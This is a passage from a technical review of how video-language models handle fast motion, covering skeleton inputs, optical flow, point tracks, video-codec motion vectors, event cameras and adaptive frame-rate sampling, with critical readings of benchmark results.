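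The joints and the video evidently contain different information, since using both beats using either alone by at least 8 points. The 2.4-point lead of joints over video is harder to interpret because the joints come from densely sampled frames and the video from sparse ones. The lead could be due to the frame rate rather than the joints themselves. The joint detector also has to process all the densely sampled frames before FiGMo starts, so some of the computation happens outside FiGMo.

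Markhorst and colleagues tested the timestamps in a better-controlled experiment. They trained one version of the model with timestamps and one without, at 20 poses a second, and then lowered the rate. The models had to find and describe each action in a sequence of movements. The F1 scores, out of 100, measure how well they located the actions.

| Poses per second | With timestamps | Without timestamps |
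|---|---|---|
| 20 | 97.5 | 78.6 |
| 10 | 96.8 | 29.0 |
| 5 | 84.0 | 15.9 |

Without timestamps, a sequence with half as many poses looks like the same movement at double speed. The versions differ in nothing else, so this is strong evidence that a model needs to know the interval between its inputs. However, the sequences were clean 3D skeletons, and joints detected in ordinary video are noisier.

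Skeletons leave out objects, contact and the surroundings. They could help a model count the claps in the example clip, but a typical body skeleton ends at the wrists, so it cannot show whether the palms touched or the thumb shifted.

### Detailed descriptions of movement

Another approach changes the training text and keeps the encoder's design. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MotionAtlas*, built a set of 159,000 descriptions of how one marked person or object moves. The descriptions average 212 words and 23 verbs, compared with 74 words and 13 verbs in TarsierRecap, an existing set of general captions.

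Qwen3-VL-235B wrote the descriptions. Software first selected objects that moved more than their surroundings. The model then divided each clip into events, zoomed in on the object and described each event twice. Where the two descriptions conflicted, it looked at the video again and chose among the conflicting claims and a false one added as a check. On the team's own test, the descriptions were 39.9% accurate with the full process, 36.4% without the second look at the video and 32.7% without the zoom.

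Liu, Wang and colleagues tested what the new descriptions add by training Qwen3-VL-4B on a data mixture that included them and on the same mixture with general captions in their place.

| Training | MotionBench (%) | TOMATO (%) | FAVOR-Bench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 55.9 | 27.4 | 47.0 |
| Mixture with general captions | 60.5 | 28.4 | 52.2 |
| Mixture with motion descriptions | 61.9 | 35.2 | 55.0 |

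General captions account for 4.6 of the 6.0 points gained on MotionBench, but only 1.0 of the 7.8 on TOMATO. The TOMATO gap, which looks like the best evidence for detailed motion descriptions, depends on a single pair of runs. With a fifth or three fifths of the data, general captions scored 0.6 points higher on TOMATO than motion descriptions. Their score then dropped from 30.7% to 28.4% with the full data, so some of the final gap may be noise. On MotionBench and FAVOR-Bench, motion descriptions led at all three data sizes, usually by less than 2 points.

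The gain also varied with the starting model. Molmo2-4B, another open model, improved by 5.6 points on TOMATO but by 0.7 on MotionBench. All eight of the team's main benchmarks use video, so the results don't show whether the training made the models worse at understanding still images.

The training may have the side effect of teaching models to invent plausible detail. The models received 16 frames per clip, so in clips that last a minute, the frames are about four seconds apart. The descriptions came from a closer look at each event, so they can mention movements that the models' own frames do not show.

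### When richer captions make a model invent actions

*Beyond Scene Shortcuts* (Zhu, Huang and Zhao, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-VL-7B, after training on detailed captions, described the surroundings correctly but invented actions that suited them, such as opening a drawer and taking out a bowl. Objects and rooms stay visible in every frame, so a model can match them to words more easily than it can match a short movement.

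To stop the model from using the surroundings as a clue, they insert a clip of an action at a random point among unrelated background clips and keep the action's caption as the target. The model can produce the caption only by finding the right clip, though objects in that clip can still reveal the action.

A later stage uses reinforcement learning, and one of its rewards is for strong, even attention to the relevant visual tokens. Zhu, Huang and Zhao choose these tokens by measuring the model's attention to each visual token while it processes the correct caption, then selecting the top quarter. If that attention is on the wrong objects, the reward can reinforce the mistake.

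In a human evaluation, invented actions fell from 28.8% to 19.7% compared with a model given matched ordinary training. The share of real actions that the model mentioned rose from 70.2% to 75.6%. Shorter, more cautious descriptions would not explain both changes, because they would also have mentioned fewer real actions.

The largest gain was on the team's own multiple-choice test about the reasons behind actions, where accuracy rose from 45.3% to 91.5%. This gain is also the least informative, because the test questions came from the same automatically generated set as the training questions and the model may have learned the style of the questions and answers.

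On MotionBench, an outside benchmark, the full training raised accuracy from 54.8% to 57.8% at 2 fps. Zhu, Huang and Zhao also measured the effects of training and extra frames separately. Raising the original model from 2 to 4 fps added about 1 point, while training added 3.3 points at 4 fps. Training helped more than doubling the frame rate did, but extra frames add little on this benchmark, since people can verify a typical answer at 1.9 fps. Frame rate could matter more for a camera flash or a single palm contact. On repetition counting, which often does need a higher rate, the trained model scored 31.5% at 2 fps, slightly below the original model's 33.3%.

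## Optical flow, point tracks and video-codec motion as added input

Extra frames use up the context budget, and training on motion did little to improve the counting of repeated movements. Another remedy is to have separate software measure the movement across every frame of the original video, then give the language model a compact record of it alongside a few ordinary frames. The software can compute this record from the pixels or read it from the video file, which already contains a rough description of how each part of the picture moved.

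### The optical flow equation

The classic methods for computing optical flow, the movement of each pixel between two frames, assume that a moving point keeps its brightness. Let I(x, y, t) be the brightness at column x and row y in frame t. If the point there moves by u columns and v rows before the next frame, then

I(x + u, y + v, t + 1) = I(x, y, t)

For a small movement, the left side is approximately I + I_x u + I_y v + I_t. Here I_x and I_y are the changes in brightness from one pixel to the next, across and down the picture, and I_t is the change at the same pixel from one frame to the next. Subtracting I from both sides leaves

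I_x u + I_y v + I_t = 0

Classical optical flow has one equation per pixel and two unknowns, the horizontal movement u and the vertical movement v. For a pixel on a vertical edge, brightness might rise by 40 per column and stay the same from row to row. If the pixel darkens by 80 between frames, the equation becomes 40u − 80 = 0, so the edge moved two columns to the right. The vertical movement drops out, so any value of v fits. Researchers call this the aperture problem. It also affects an escalator step, whose long horizontal edge shows movement up or down the picture but not along the edge.

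Estimators therefore need a further assumption. The Lucas–Kanade method assumes that neighbouring pixels move together and solves their equations jointly. If a pixel nearby lies on a horizontal edge, with I_x = 0, I_y = 30 and I_t = 30, its equation gives v = −1. Together the two pixels fix the movement at two columns to the right and one row up. The Horn–Schunck method assumes that flow varies smoothly across the picture and minimises this sum over all pixels:

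(I_x u + I_y v + I_t)² + α² × (change in u and v between neighbouring pixels)²

A larger α makes the flow smoother. Smoothing fills in the flow in plain areas such as a wall, where the brightness hardly varies and the equation contains almost no information about motion. It also blurs the boundary between a moving hand and a still background.

### Matching frames instead of solving for small shifts

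The optical flow equation holds only for small movements, but a fast hand may move 15 pixels between frames. The older remedy is to estimate the flow on frames shrunk eightfold, where 15 pixels become about two, and then refine it at larger sizes. *Learning Optical Flow with Task-Oriented Feature Adaptation* (2026) notes that this can miss small, fast objects and that errors from the small frames are hard to correct later. For example, a ball six pixels wide covers less than one pixel in the shrunken frame.

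RAFT, the estimator on which many recent ones build, avoids the shrunken frames. It computes a vector for each position in both frames and scores how well every position in one matches every position in the other. It starts with a flow map that shows no movement and repeatedly corrects it using the match scores around its current estimate. RAFT works at an eighth of the frame's width and height, so a 640 by 360 frame has 3,600 positions and each pair of frames needs about 13 million comparisons. At 1280 by 720, each pair needs 207 million. *MegaFlow* (2026) describes a newer estimator that also uses several successive frames, which helps where one object hides another.

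### A movement that cancels out between sampled frames

The clapping clip shows what the native frames add. Suppose each clap lasts ten native frames, during which the right palm moves 60 pixels away from the point of contact and back.

| Native frame | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from contact (pixels) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 30 | 45 | 60 | 45 | 30 | 15 | 0 |
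| Flow since the previous frame | | 0 | 0 | +15 | +15 | +15 | +15 | −15 | −15 | −15 | −15 |

At 1 fps the palm is in the same place in every sampled frame, so flow computed between those frames would be zero. Flow between native frames also adds up to zero, but the individual values show the palm travelling 120 pixels per clap (360 pixels a second) and reversing direction twice per clap (six times a second). A program could count the 30 claps from the sign changes.

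Computing optical flow at the video's native frame rate also avoids the aliasing that makes the escalator appear to run backwards at 2 fps. At 30 fps, each step moves only 1/24 of the distance to the next step from one frame to the next, so the nearest step in the following frame is the same step.

To produce the second row of the table, the software has to follow the same patch of skin. It looks up the flow at the palm's position, moves to the new position and looks up the flow there. Small errors accumulate, and the software loses track of the palm as soon as something hides it.

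Few systems give the flow itself to a language model. *Flow4Agent* (2025), which describes its model as the first to use optical flow for video understanding with a language model, uses flow to group frames into scenes and to discard tokens from areas that hardly change. The flow affects which tokens the language model receives but adds no tokens. Upadhyay and colleagues came closer to a direct input for SpookyBench when they computed outlines from flow, which made the motion visible in each frame. *MotionSight* (2025) also changes the frames instead of the model, and found that adding artificial motion blur made models considerably better at identifying camera movement.

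### Point tracks and Motion-as-Prompt

A point track follows one chosen point through all the frames, recording its position and whether it is visible in each. Optical flow covers every pixel but only two frames, while point tracks cover a few points over the whole video and can resume when a hidden point reappears.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Motion-as-Prompt*, draw such tracks onto the pictures that a model receives. The model needs no training, so the method also works with commercial models such as GPT-5.5. It has five steps:

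1. A tracking program, CoTracker3, follows a grid of 10 by 10 points through all native frames. It starts a new grid at fixed intervals, such as every second, to pick up objects that enter late.
2. The software finds the single combination of shift, rotation and change of scale that best explains how all visible points moved between two frames. It treats this as camera movement and subtracts it.
3. It gives every frame a motion score, the sum of the remaining speed, acceleration and change of direction, averaged over the visible points.
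4. It spreads a quarter of the allowed frames evenly over the video and places the rest at peaks of the motion score, with a minimum gap between them.
5. On each chosen frame it draws the path that the moving points have taken since the previous chosen frame, with a circle at the end. A text prompt tells the model how to use the marks.

Sun and colleagues tested the method at 1 fps on two sets of videos. CLEVRER contains computer-generated clips of simple objects moving and colliding. Something-Something-v2 contains real clips of people handling objects, and its answer options replace every object's name with "something", so the model has to recognise the action.

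| Task | GPT-5.5, plain frames (%) | GPT-5.5, Motion-as-Prompt (%) | Qwen3-VL-2B, plain frames (%) | Qwen3-VL-2B, Motion-as-Prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether an object is present | 87.9 | 87.4 | 63.1 | 69.2 |
| Direction of movement | 72.5 | 75.5 | 40.5 | 40.5 |
| Number of moving objects | 69.5 | 72.0 | 53.5 | 54.0 |
| Properties of moving objects | 81.5 | 85.0 | 76.0 | 79.5 |
| What would have happened otherwise | 63.0 | 75.5 | 55.0 | 59.0 |
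| CLEVRER average | 74.9 | 79.1 | 57.6 | 60.4 |
| Something-Something-v2 | 71.1 | 80.0 | 51.8 | 53.2 |

GPT-5.5 gained 4.2 points on CLEVRER and 8.9 on Something-Something-v2. Three fifths of the CLEVRER gain comes from counterfactual questions, where a drawn path helps a model predict how a movement continues. Each CLEVRER task has about 200 questions, so gains of 2.5 to 3.5 points amount to five to seven questions and could be due to chance.

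On CLEVRER, GPT-5.5 gained more from timestamps than from the drawn paths, although Sun and colleagues credit the paths with most of the improvement. They added timestamps to the frames first, then the paths, then the choice of frames. Of the 4.2-point gain, the paths contributed 1.3 and the choice of frames 1.0, which leaves 1.9 for the timestamps. Qwen3-VL-2B had timestamps from the start, and the paths added 1.8 points. Sun and colleagues report no such breakdown for Something-Something-v2, where the gain was largest.

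Qwen3-VL-2B did not get better at identifying direction of movement when the frames had paths drawn on them, though direction should be the easiest thing to read from a line with a circle at its end. GPT-5.5 scored 84.5% on this task when the frames instead had numbered outlines around each object, nine points more than with the paths. For that model, the harder part seems to have been finding the same object in each frame.

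With evenly spaced frames, the paths also helped Qwen3-VL-2B steadily more as the frame rate rose from 0.5 to 1 to 2 fps. With only two or three frames, a complicated movement becomes one coarse stroke, which can cover part of the picture. The method therefore complements a higher frame rate rather than replacing it.

The settings would work poorly on the clapping clip. The software draws a path only for points that move more than 3% of the frame's width, which is 38 pixels at full size, so it would not draw the thumb's 12-pixel shift. The tracked points are also about 128 pixels apart horizontally, so there may be none on the thumb. The palms move far enough, but they retrace the same path, so three claps would produce much the same line as one.

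Tracking took about 0.8 seconds for a five-second CLEVRER clip and 1.9 seconds for an eleven-second one. Sun and colleagues also report, based on TempCompass, that the method does not harm other kinds of understanding. However, they tested only the choice of frames there, without the drawn paths, so the result does not show whether the paths interfere with that understanding.

### Motion vectors and residuals in a video file

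Video files already contain a record of movement that takes less computation to obtain. A video codec (the software that compresses and decompresses video) stores an occasional complete picture, called an I-frame. A P-frame stores only how the picture differs from an earlier frame, and a B-frame also draws on a later one. An I-frame and the frames that depend on it form a group of pictures, often several seconds long.

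To encode a P-frame, the codec divides it into blocks, typically 16 by 16 pixels, and searches the earlier frame for a similar block. The displacement between the two is the motion vector, and whatever differences remain are the residual. Suppose one row of pixels has the brightness values 10, 10, 90, 90, 10, 10 in one frame and 10, 10, 10, 90, 92, 10 in the next. For the two pixels with values 90 and 92, the best match is the pair 90, 90 one place to the left. The motion vector is one pixel to the right, and the residual is 0, 2. The player reverses the process:

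new frame at pixel i = previous frame at pixel (i − motion vector) + residual

A 1280 by 720 frame has 3,600 blocks. Their motion vectors contain 7,200 numbers, compared with about 2.8 million colour values in the full frame. A program can read the vectors while decoding the file, without estimating optical flow.

Jin, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Video-LaVIT*, gave a language model motion vectors rather than optical flow, which they judged to require too much computation for training on millions of videos. Their system turns each I-frame into about 90 tokens. A trained network then compresses the motion vectors of the next 24 frames, at 6 fps, into 135 tokens from a vocabulary of 1,024. Four seconds of video therefore take about 225 tokens, around a tenth of what 24 full frames would need.

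On MSVD-QA, a set of questions about short clips, accuracy was 73.2% with motion tokens and 67.3% without them. On ActivityNet-QA, a set about human activities, it was 50.1% with them and 47.4% without. The version without motion tokens received 16 evenly spaced frames instead, so the two inputs differed in more than motion. The motion tokens are also coarse in time. They divide the four seconds into three steps, so at three claps per second each step would contain four claps.

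### CoPE-VideoLM

Video-LaVIT leaves out the residuals, which record changes that displacement alone cannot explain, such as an object coming into view. *CoPE-VideoLM* (Sarkar, Pautrat and colleagues, 2026) uses both motion vectors and residuals. Ordinary vision encoders expect colour images, and *Visual Token Coding for Video Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) points out that motion vectors and residuals do not fit that input, so CoPE-VideoLM has a small additional encoder for them.

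The system starts from LLaVA-Video-7B. It sends I-frames through the usual vision encoder, which produces 196 tokens for each. A new encoder has two branches, one that condenses the motion vectors of the whole picture into four tokens and another that condenses the residuals into four more. Sarkar and colleagues first trained this new encoder to predict the tokens that the usual encoder would produce for a frame, given the previous frame's tokens and the codec data. They then trained the whole system on 1.39 million questions and answers.

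They re-encoded all videos at 30 fps with one I-frame every eight seconds. By default, the system combines the changes from 30 successive frames into one set of eight tokens per second of video. The table gives the number of tokens for eight seconds of video, excluding the tokens that separate frames.

| Input | Tokens |
|---|---|
| All 240 frames as full pictures | 47,040 |
| One full picture and 239 separate sets of changes | 2,108 |
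| Eight full pictures (1 fps) | 1,568 |
| One full picture and seven combined sets of changes | 252 |

Covering every native frame would take only a third more resources than ordinary sampling at 1 fps. Sarkar and colleagues trained the model on only one set of changes per second and did not test full coverage.

The default setting loses most of the advantage for fast movement because it combines the codec's recorded changes into a single difference from the frame one second earlier. If a person claps exactly three times in that second, their hands are back where they started and the difference is close to zero. The codec recorded each swing, but the summary that reaches the language model is nearly the same as for a person holding still.

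On PerceptionTest, a benchmark of short diagnostic videos, the comparison with LLaVA-Video separates two sources of improvement.

| Full pictures per eight seconds | LLaVA-Video, pictures only (%) | CoPE-VideoLM, pictures only (%) | CoPE-VideoLM with codec tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.4 | 63.1 | 65.5 |
| 2 | 62.1 | 66.2 | 68.7 |
| 4 | 63.6 | 68.1 | 70.3 |

The codec tokens add 2.2 to 2.5 points. The other 2.7 to 4.5 points of the gain come from the additional training, since they remain when the model receives no codec data. On TOMATO, which was built to test motion, the tokens add 3.8 points when the model gets one full picture per eight seconds, but only 0.6 points when it gets two in the same span and 1.5 when it gets four.

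Another test shows that the codec tokens contain information about what happens next. The task was to pick out the frame one second after a given frame from all the other frames of the video. Comparing ordinary encoder vectors by similarity identified the right frame 11% of the time, and adding the codec data raised this to 30%.

The time savings are clearer than the accuracy gains. With one full frame every eight seconds, the model started answering after 0.33 seconds, compared with 2.39 seconds for LLaVA-Video with 64 frames.

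Sarkar and colleagues also tried two and three sets of changes per second. Accuracy on TempCompass rose from 66.9% at 1 fps to 68.9% at 2 fps and was 68.7% at 3 fps. They describe all three versions as having one full picture per eight seconds, but the token counts they list, 880, 1,760 and 2,640, match four, eight and twelve. If the counts are right, the extra pictures could explain the gain.

### RESUME

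The same motion vectors can describe different events, depending on what the earlier frame showed in the same place. Vectors pointing right could mean that a ball rolled right or that a person stepped right. CoPE-VideoLM encodes each set of changes without the frame it applies to and leaves the language model to connect the two. *RESUME* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) connects them before the language model.

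Their encoder keeps a running summary, called the state, of 16 vectors with 512 numbers each. The I-frame supplies its initial value. Each new set of motion vectors and residuals then updates it:

new state = old state + gate × update(old state, new changes)

The gate is a set of learned values between 0 and 1 that control how much of the update to write. After each update, the encoder reads eight tokens from the state, the same number that CoPE-VideoLM uses. The next I-frame resets the state.

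During training, these tokens had to match the ordinary encoder's output for the real frame. Another loss term compared the change from one step to the next with the change in the real frames. Without it, the encoder could do well by producing plausible frames while ignoring the movement between them. The table below compares the finished model with its two predecessors.

| Benchmark | LLaVA-Video-7B (%) | CoPE-VideoLM (%) | RESUME (%) |
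|---|---|---|---|
| TempCompass | 66.6 | 68.9 | 69.4 |
| TOMATO | 24.9 | 28.3 | 30.0 |
| MVBench | 58.6 | 61.9 | 62.5 |
| PerceptionTest | 67.9 | 70.3 | 71.2 |
| Video-MME | 63.3 | 61.9 | 61.9 |
| LVBench (long videos) | 44.2 | 46.4 | 43.2 |

Both codec models beat LLaVA-Video on the three temporal benchmarks and PerceptionTest, but they score 1.4 points lower on Video-MME. RESUME beats CoPE-VideoLM by 0.5 to 1.7 points on the temporal benchmarks but trails it by 3.2 points on long videos. Zhang and colleagues attribute the losses to their training data. Because the two codec models were trained on different data, RESUME's small leads are weak evidence that the carried state helps.

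Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of the state by giving the model 8 or 16 I-frames with and without the tokens read from the state. The tokens added 0.8 and 1.3 points on Video-MME, and 0.6 and 0.9 on LVBench. Because the I-frames were the same, they conclude that the state alone explains the gain. But the tokens came from all 64 groups of pictures, including those whose I-frames the model did not receive, and each group's state starts from that group's I-frame. The tokens could therefore have helped by carrying information about the missing I-frames, with no contribution from motion.

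The direct tests of the state are more informative, although they cover only 40 videos. Applying the changes in the correct order matched the real frames better than applying them in a shuffled order in 65% of videos. After eight updates, the carried state was more accurate than a version without memory in 75% of videos.

RESUME also updates about once per second and measures changes from the I-frame, so it too misses a clap if the hands are back where they started by the next update. Neither paper tested its model on Moment-Video or FPS-Bench, whose questions depend on brief events.

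### Codec data as a guide to token selection

Codec data can also help compress tokens that a model has already computed. Methods that merge similar tokens over time have to find where each part of the picture was in the previous sampled frame, and comparing all tokens with one another is slow. *Video Codec-Guided Training-Free Token Compression for Video Large Language Models* (Sheng, Liu and Chen, 2026) uses the video file's motion vectors to narrow the search.

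The software starts at a token in one sampled frame and follows the motion vectors back through the intermediate frames to a predicted position in the previous sampled frame. It then compares the token only with those near that position, normally at most 25. Before merging any tokens, it uses large residuals to find tokens that may show something new and protects some of them. In both steps, it uses the codec data only to find candidates and the vision encoder's vectors to choose among them.

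On LLaVA-OneVision, the codec-guided version of FlashVID made 65% fewer comparisons between frames and 80% to 97% fewer within frames than the original. With a quarter of the tokens kept, both versions averaged 58.7% over four benchmarks, compared with 58.4% for the uncompressed model. But on MVBench, the one of the four that concentrates on temporal tasks, the codec-guided version scored 0.8 to 1.5 points below the original at every level of compression.

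This method uses the motion vectors of all native frames, unlike CoPE-VideoLM and RESUME in their default settings. But it uses them only to select among tokens from the sampled frames, so it still misses a palm contact that happens between two of those frames.

Sheng and colleagues list several other models from 2026 that include codec data in their input. AdaCodec, for example, uses full tokens for frames that are hard to predict from earlier ones and a few compact tokens for the rest.

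### Event cameras

Optical flow, point tracks and codec data all depend on frames, so none of them can recover anything that happened while the shutter was closed. An event camera has no shutter or frames. Whenever a pixel's brightness changes, that pixel independently outputs its position, the time and whether it became brighter or darker. *How Far Can Frozen Vision-Language Models Go on Event Data?* (2026) describes the timing as accurate to about a microsecond, with little motion blur.

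An event camera directly reports I_t, the change in brightness over time in the flow equation. It produces almost no data for a still scene and a stream of data for a moving edge. Its output is a list of events, so it does not fit models trained on images. *How Far Can Frozen Vision-Language Models Go on Event Data?* examines how much an unmodified model can do when software converts the events into a single image. This kind of conversion loses the order of events within the period the image covers, unless the image encodes time, for example as colour.

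*EventFlash* (2026) instead trains a model for the purpose, with an encoder that starts from CLIP's weights and a Qwen2.5 language model. In one selected example it recognises a bullet hitting a doll, which shows that the approach can work at such speeds but not how reliably. *EventSTU* (2025) uses event data to help an ordinary video-language model process long recordings. Its benchmark pairs event data with normal video from drones, vehicles, walking robots and hand-held devices, in clips averaging 4.3 minutes. These methods all need a special camera during recording, so they can't be used on existing footage.

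### Errors in the motion signal

A motion cue helps only if it is accurate, and the assumption of constant brightness often fails. A camera flash brightens a whole scene without moving anything. At a pixel where I_x is 40, a sudden brightness increase of 80 gives u = −2, a false movement of two pixels to the left. Shadows and reflections cause similar errors.

Blur makes matching harder. *Rethinking Dense Optical Flow without Test-Time Scaling* (2026) lists RAFT's average error on scenes from the animated film *Sintel* as 0.77 pixels in the clean version and 1.22 pixels in the version with motion blur and other effects. The thumb moves 2 pixels per native frame at full size and 1 pixel at 640 by 360, so an error of this size could hide this movement. But the average includes large, fast movements, and errors on slow ones are probably smaller.

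Camera movement adds to the flow of everything in the picture. If a pan slides the background 10 pixels to the left per frame, the opening palm's flow becomes +5 instead of +15 and the closing palm's −25 instead of −15. Motion-as-Prompt subtracts a single shift, rotation and change of scale, which cannot describe a scene where near objects slide faster than distant ones. If an escalator fills most of the picture, the software may also treat its movement as the camera's. Motion-as-Prompt uses this correction only to choose frames. It draws the paths from the uncorrected tracks, so a pan can cover the background with lines.

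Codec vectors can also misrepresent motion, because an encoder chooses them to make the file small. On a plain wall, many blocks match equally well, and the encoder can pick whichever vector takes the fewest bits. On an escalator, a block one step away looks the same as the right one. A single vector also covers a whole block, even if half of it shows a moving thumb and half a still palm. Sheng and colleagues call codec signals "noisy and not task-aware" and point out that a large residual may come from texture or compression errors. Sarkar and colleagues leave open how much the codec, bit rate and encoding quality matter, because they re-encoded every video to one standard. They also left out B-frames, which many ordinary files contain.

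Even an accurate cue measures only displacement, so it doesn't show what happened. If the person in the example clip stops a centimetre short on one clap, the palm's flow is zero for two frames, as it would be if the palms touched.

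## Raising the frame rate only where it is needed

To report whether two palms touched, a model still needs a frame of the contact. Sending every native frame would supply it, but a fixed context budget would then cover very little time. *FastBench* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) calculates this tradeoff for models that watch a live stream, using a budget of 248,832,000 pixels, or 120 frames at 1920 by 1080. Those frames cover the last 60 seconds at 2 fps but only the last 4 seconds at 30 fps.

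Most of a typical video is uneventful, so a system could sample frames sparsely by default and densely around fast events. But it first has to find those events, and the sparse frames it searches may not show them.

### How FastBench got its questions

Gemini 3.1 Pro suggested 89 search terms for scenes with fast action. For each term, a model read the titles and viewer comments of the 200 most popular videos and looked for signs of a sudden event, such as viewers recommending slow playback. Hu and colleagues cut the resulting 766 videos into 33,619 clips of up to five seconds and turned them into questions in four steps:

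1. Gemini 3.1 Pro watched each clip at its native frame rate and proposed questions with answers. This produced 16,702 candidates.
2. The model tried to answer each question from a 2 fps copy of the clip. The team dropped the questions it got right.
3. For the others, segmentation software outlined the object in question and the tracker CoTracker3 followed points on it. The model checked its answer against the tracked coordinates, which in one case corrected a count of two punches to three. Steps 2 and 3 left 3,102 questions.
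4. Ten people compared each video with its 2 fps copy in three rounds of checks. They kept 306 questions whose answers were correct, clear and dependent on the higher frame rate.

Human reviewers rejected nine out of ten questions that had passed the automatic checks, which is a reason to be wary of benchmarks that rely on automatic checks alone.

The test videos average 45 seconds and arrive in one-second chunks. After each chunk, the model either waits or answers. It scores zero if it answers too early or more than four seconds after the event, and a language model grades the other answers. The scores therefore depend on both perception and timing. VideoChat3, a model with 4 billion parameters, scored 0% on every question about a current or past event, which looks more like a failure to follow the answering procedure than a failure of perception.

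Gemini 3.5 Flash scored highest among the models without special frame-rate control, at 50.7%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 46.7%, the open model JoyAI-VL-Interaction 44.1% and Qwen3-VL-8B 32.9%. The test does not include GPT-6 Astra or a human reference score.

### How the AI filter shapes the scores

Gemini 3.1 Pro could only propose questions about events it detected at the native frame rate. Movements it missed are probably underrepresented, so FastBench may be easier than real fast footage for any model that gets enough frames. The benchmark may also favour Gemini 3.5 Flash, which comes from the same family and may detect the same events.

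The 2 fps filter works in the opposite direction. It removes questions that a strong model could answer from sparse frames, which lowers every model's score at 2 fps. This selection builds in some of the improvement at higher rates, so the size of that improvement is a poor guide to how much extra frames would help with ordinary questions. A wrong answer at 2 fps also doesn't prove that the frames lacked the evidence, since models often fail even when the frames are sufficient. The human comparison with the 2 fps copy is the main safeguard against this problem.

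Even so, a few questions may not need closely spaced frames. One published example asks what an actor will do next, and the answer is that his mask and costume change from green to red. The new colour stays visible, so a few frames might be enough. Another example does need closely spaced frames, because it asks which way a disc was spinning just before it stopped.

### More frames and less history

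Hu and colleagues ran Qwen3-VL-8B at six frame rates with the same pixel budget. The second column shows how much video history fits in that budget at full 1920 by 1080 resolution.

| Frame rate | History | All questions (%) | Event after the question (%) | Event during the question (%) | Event before the question (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 fps | 60 s | 32.9 | 33.9 | 34.5 | 28.3 |
| 4 fps | 30 s | 38.6 | 37.4 | 41.1 | 38.8 |
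| 8 fps | 15 s | 40.5 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 42.5 |
| 16 fps | 7.5 s | 43.8 | 41.8 | 45.8 | 46.8 |
| 24 fps | 5 s | 44.6 | 43.5 | 46.0 | 46.2 |
| 30 fps | 4 s | 42.1 | 42.0 | 46.3 | 37.5 |

Accuracy rose by 11.7 points up to 24 fps, with half of the gain coming from the increase to 4 fps, then fell by 2.5 points at 30 fps. Most of the fall comes from questions about past events, and Hu and colleagues attribute this to the shorter history. But the history shrank by only one second, and there are only 65 such questions, so the 8.7-point drop on them amounts to about six questions. Part of that drop could be due to chance.

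It is more surprising that scores on questions about past events improved so much when the history shrank from 60 seconds to 5. This is possible only if most of these questions ask about something that happened a few seconds earlier. In the published examples, the gap between the event and the question ranges from one to about six seconds. FastBench therefore tests fast perception well but tests memory little, and models would probably score better at a much lower frame rate on a benchmark with questions about the previous minute.

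### ProactiveFrame

To get both dense frames and a longer history, Hu and colleagues propose ProactiveFrame, which needs no training. It works as follows:

1. The stream arrives at 2 fps by default.
2. After each one-second chunk, the model can answer, stay silent or output a command that requests a higher frame rate. Its instructions tell it to make this request readily, even before anyone has asked a question.
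3. From the next chunk on, the software supplies the native frame rate, typically 30 fps.
4. The software keeps the latest 90 dense frames, which cover three seconds.
5. When a fourth dense second arrives, the software thins the oldest one to 2 fps and moves it into the sparse history. The oldest sparse second drops out to make room.
6. Once the action has settled, the model outputs a command that restores the normal rate.

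When the dense window is full, the other 30 frames cover 15 seconds at 2 fps, so the model has 18 seconds of history in total. Sampling all the frames at 30 fps would reduce that to 4 seconds.

The next table compares ProactiveFrame with three fixed ways of sampling. In the third row, the model received 30 fps only during the intervals that people had marked as containing the evidence. The last three columns show results for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

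| Input | Qwen3-VL-8B, all (%) | Gemini 3.5 Flash, all (%) | Event after the question (%) | Event during the question (%) | Event before the question (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 fps | 32.9 | 50.7 | 52.7 | 48.5 | 47.7 |
| ProactiveFrame | 38.3 | 52.2 | 53.6 | 48.5 | 52.9 |
| 30 fps at marked moments, 2 fps elsewhere | 40.7 | 57.5 | 55.4 | 64.1 | 55.4 |
| 30 fps throughout | 42.1 | 55.3 | 56.3 | 58.1 | 49.5 |

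ProactiveFrame raised Gemini 3.5 Flash's score by 1.5 points, or about five questions, which could easily be noise. Qwen3-VL-8B's gain of 5.4 points is more convincing, although three questions of that gain came from a category of only eight. Both models scored higher with plain 30 fps sampling than with ProactiveFrame. At a plain 24 fps, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 44.6%, higher even than the version with marked moments.

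Hu and colleagues conclude that the central open problem is deciding when to look closer. Their results only partly support this. Perfect timing raised Gemini 3.5 Flash from 50.7% to 57.5%, which still leaves more than four in ten answers wrong. Some of those will be badly timed or badly graded, but most of the lost points on this benchmark evidently have a cause other than looking at the wrong moment.

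### Deciding to look at something unseen

The method is circular because the model must decide when to raise the frame rate from sparse frames that may have missed the event. At 2 fps, the sampled frames miss most palm contacts. In ProactiveFrame, even when a frame does catch a contact, the higher rate starts only with the next second of video, after the contact is over.

The model can respond only to advance signs, such as a raised arm or two cars closing on each other. Many fast events have such signs, but a camera flash doesn't. In one FastBench video, someone removes a wooden board from between two metal rods, and the rods touch and spark. The sparks are easy to see and would be a good reason to look closer, but by then their cause has passed. Gemini 3.5 Flash attributed the sparks to a capacitor's discharge and didn't mention the board.

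The scores by type of question fit this account. When the event comes after the question, the question alerts the model, and ProactiveFrame scored within two points of the marked moments. When the question arrives during the event, the model must already have requested dense frames. On those questions, ProactiveFrame gave Gemini 3.5 Flash no gain over 2 fps and left it 15.6 points below the marked moments, while Qwen3-VL-8B was 11.5 points below. There are only 73 such questions, so the exact gaps are uncertain. Questions about past events fit less well, because they give no warning either, yet Gemini 3.5 Flash gained 5.2 points on them.

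With recorded video, the model can go back, so after seeing the sparks it could rewatch the preceding second at 30 fps. But this only works if the sparse view contains some trace of the event. Long, Zheng and colleagues (2026) calculated in *VideoNexus* how often it does for LVBench, a set of 1,549 questions about hour-long videos. The benchmark's creators marked where the evidence for each answer lies. With 64 evenly spaced frames per video, about one a minute, at least one frame falls within the evidence for 46% of all questions and 29% of those about key details, such as brief on-screen text. With 1,024 frames, these figures rise to 81% and 57%.

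The median piece of evidence in LVBench lasts 17 seconds, which is long compared with the events in FastBench. At 1,024 frames an hour, frames are about four seconds apart, so a single palm contact would have roughly a 2.5% chance of appearing in any of them.

### Agentic video understanding in Gemini

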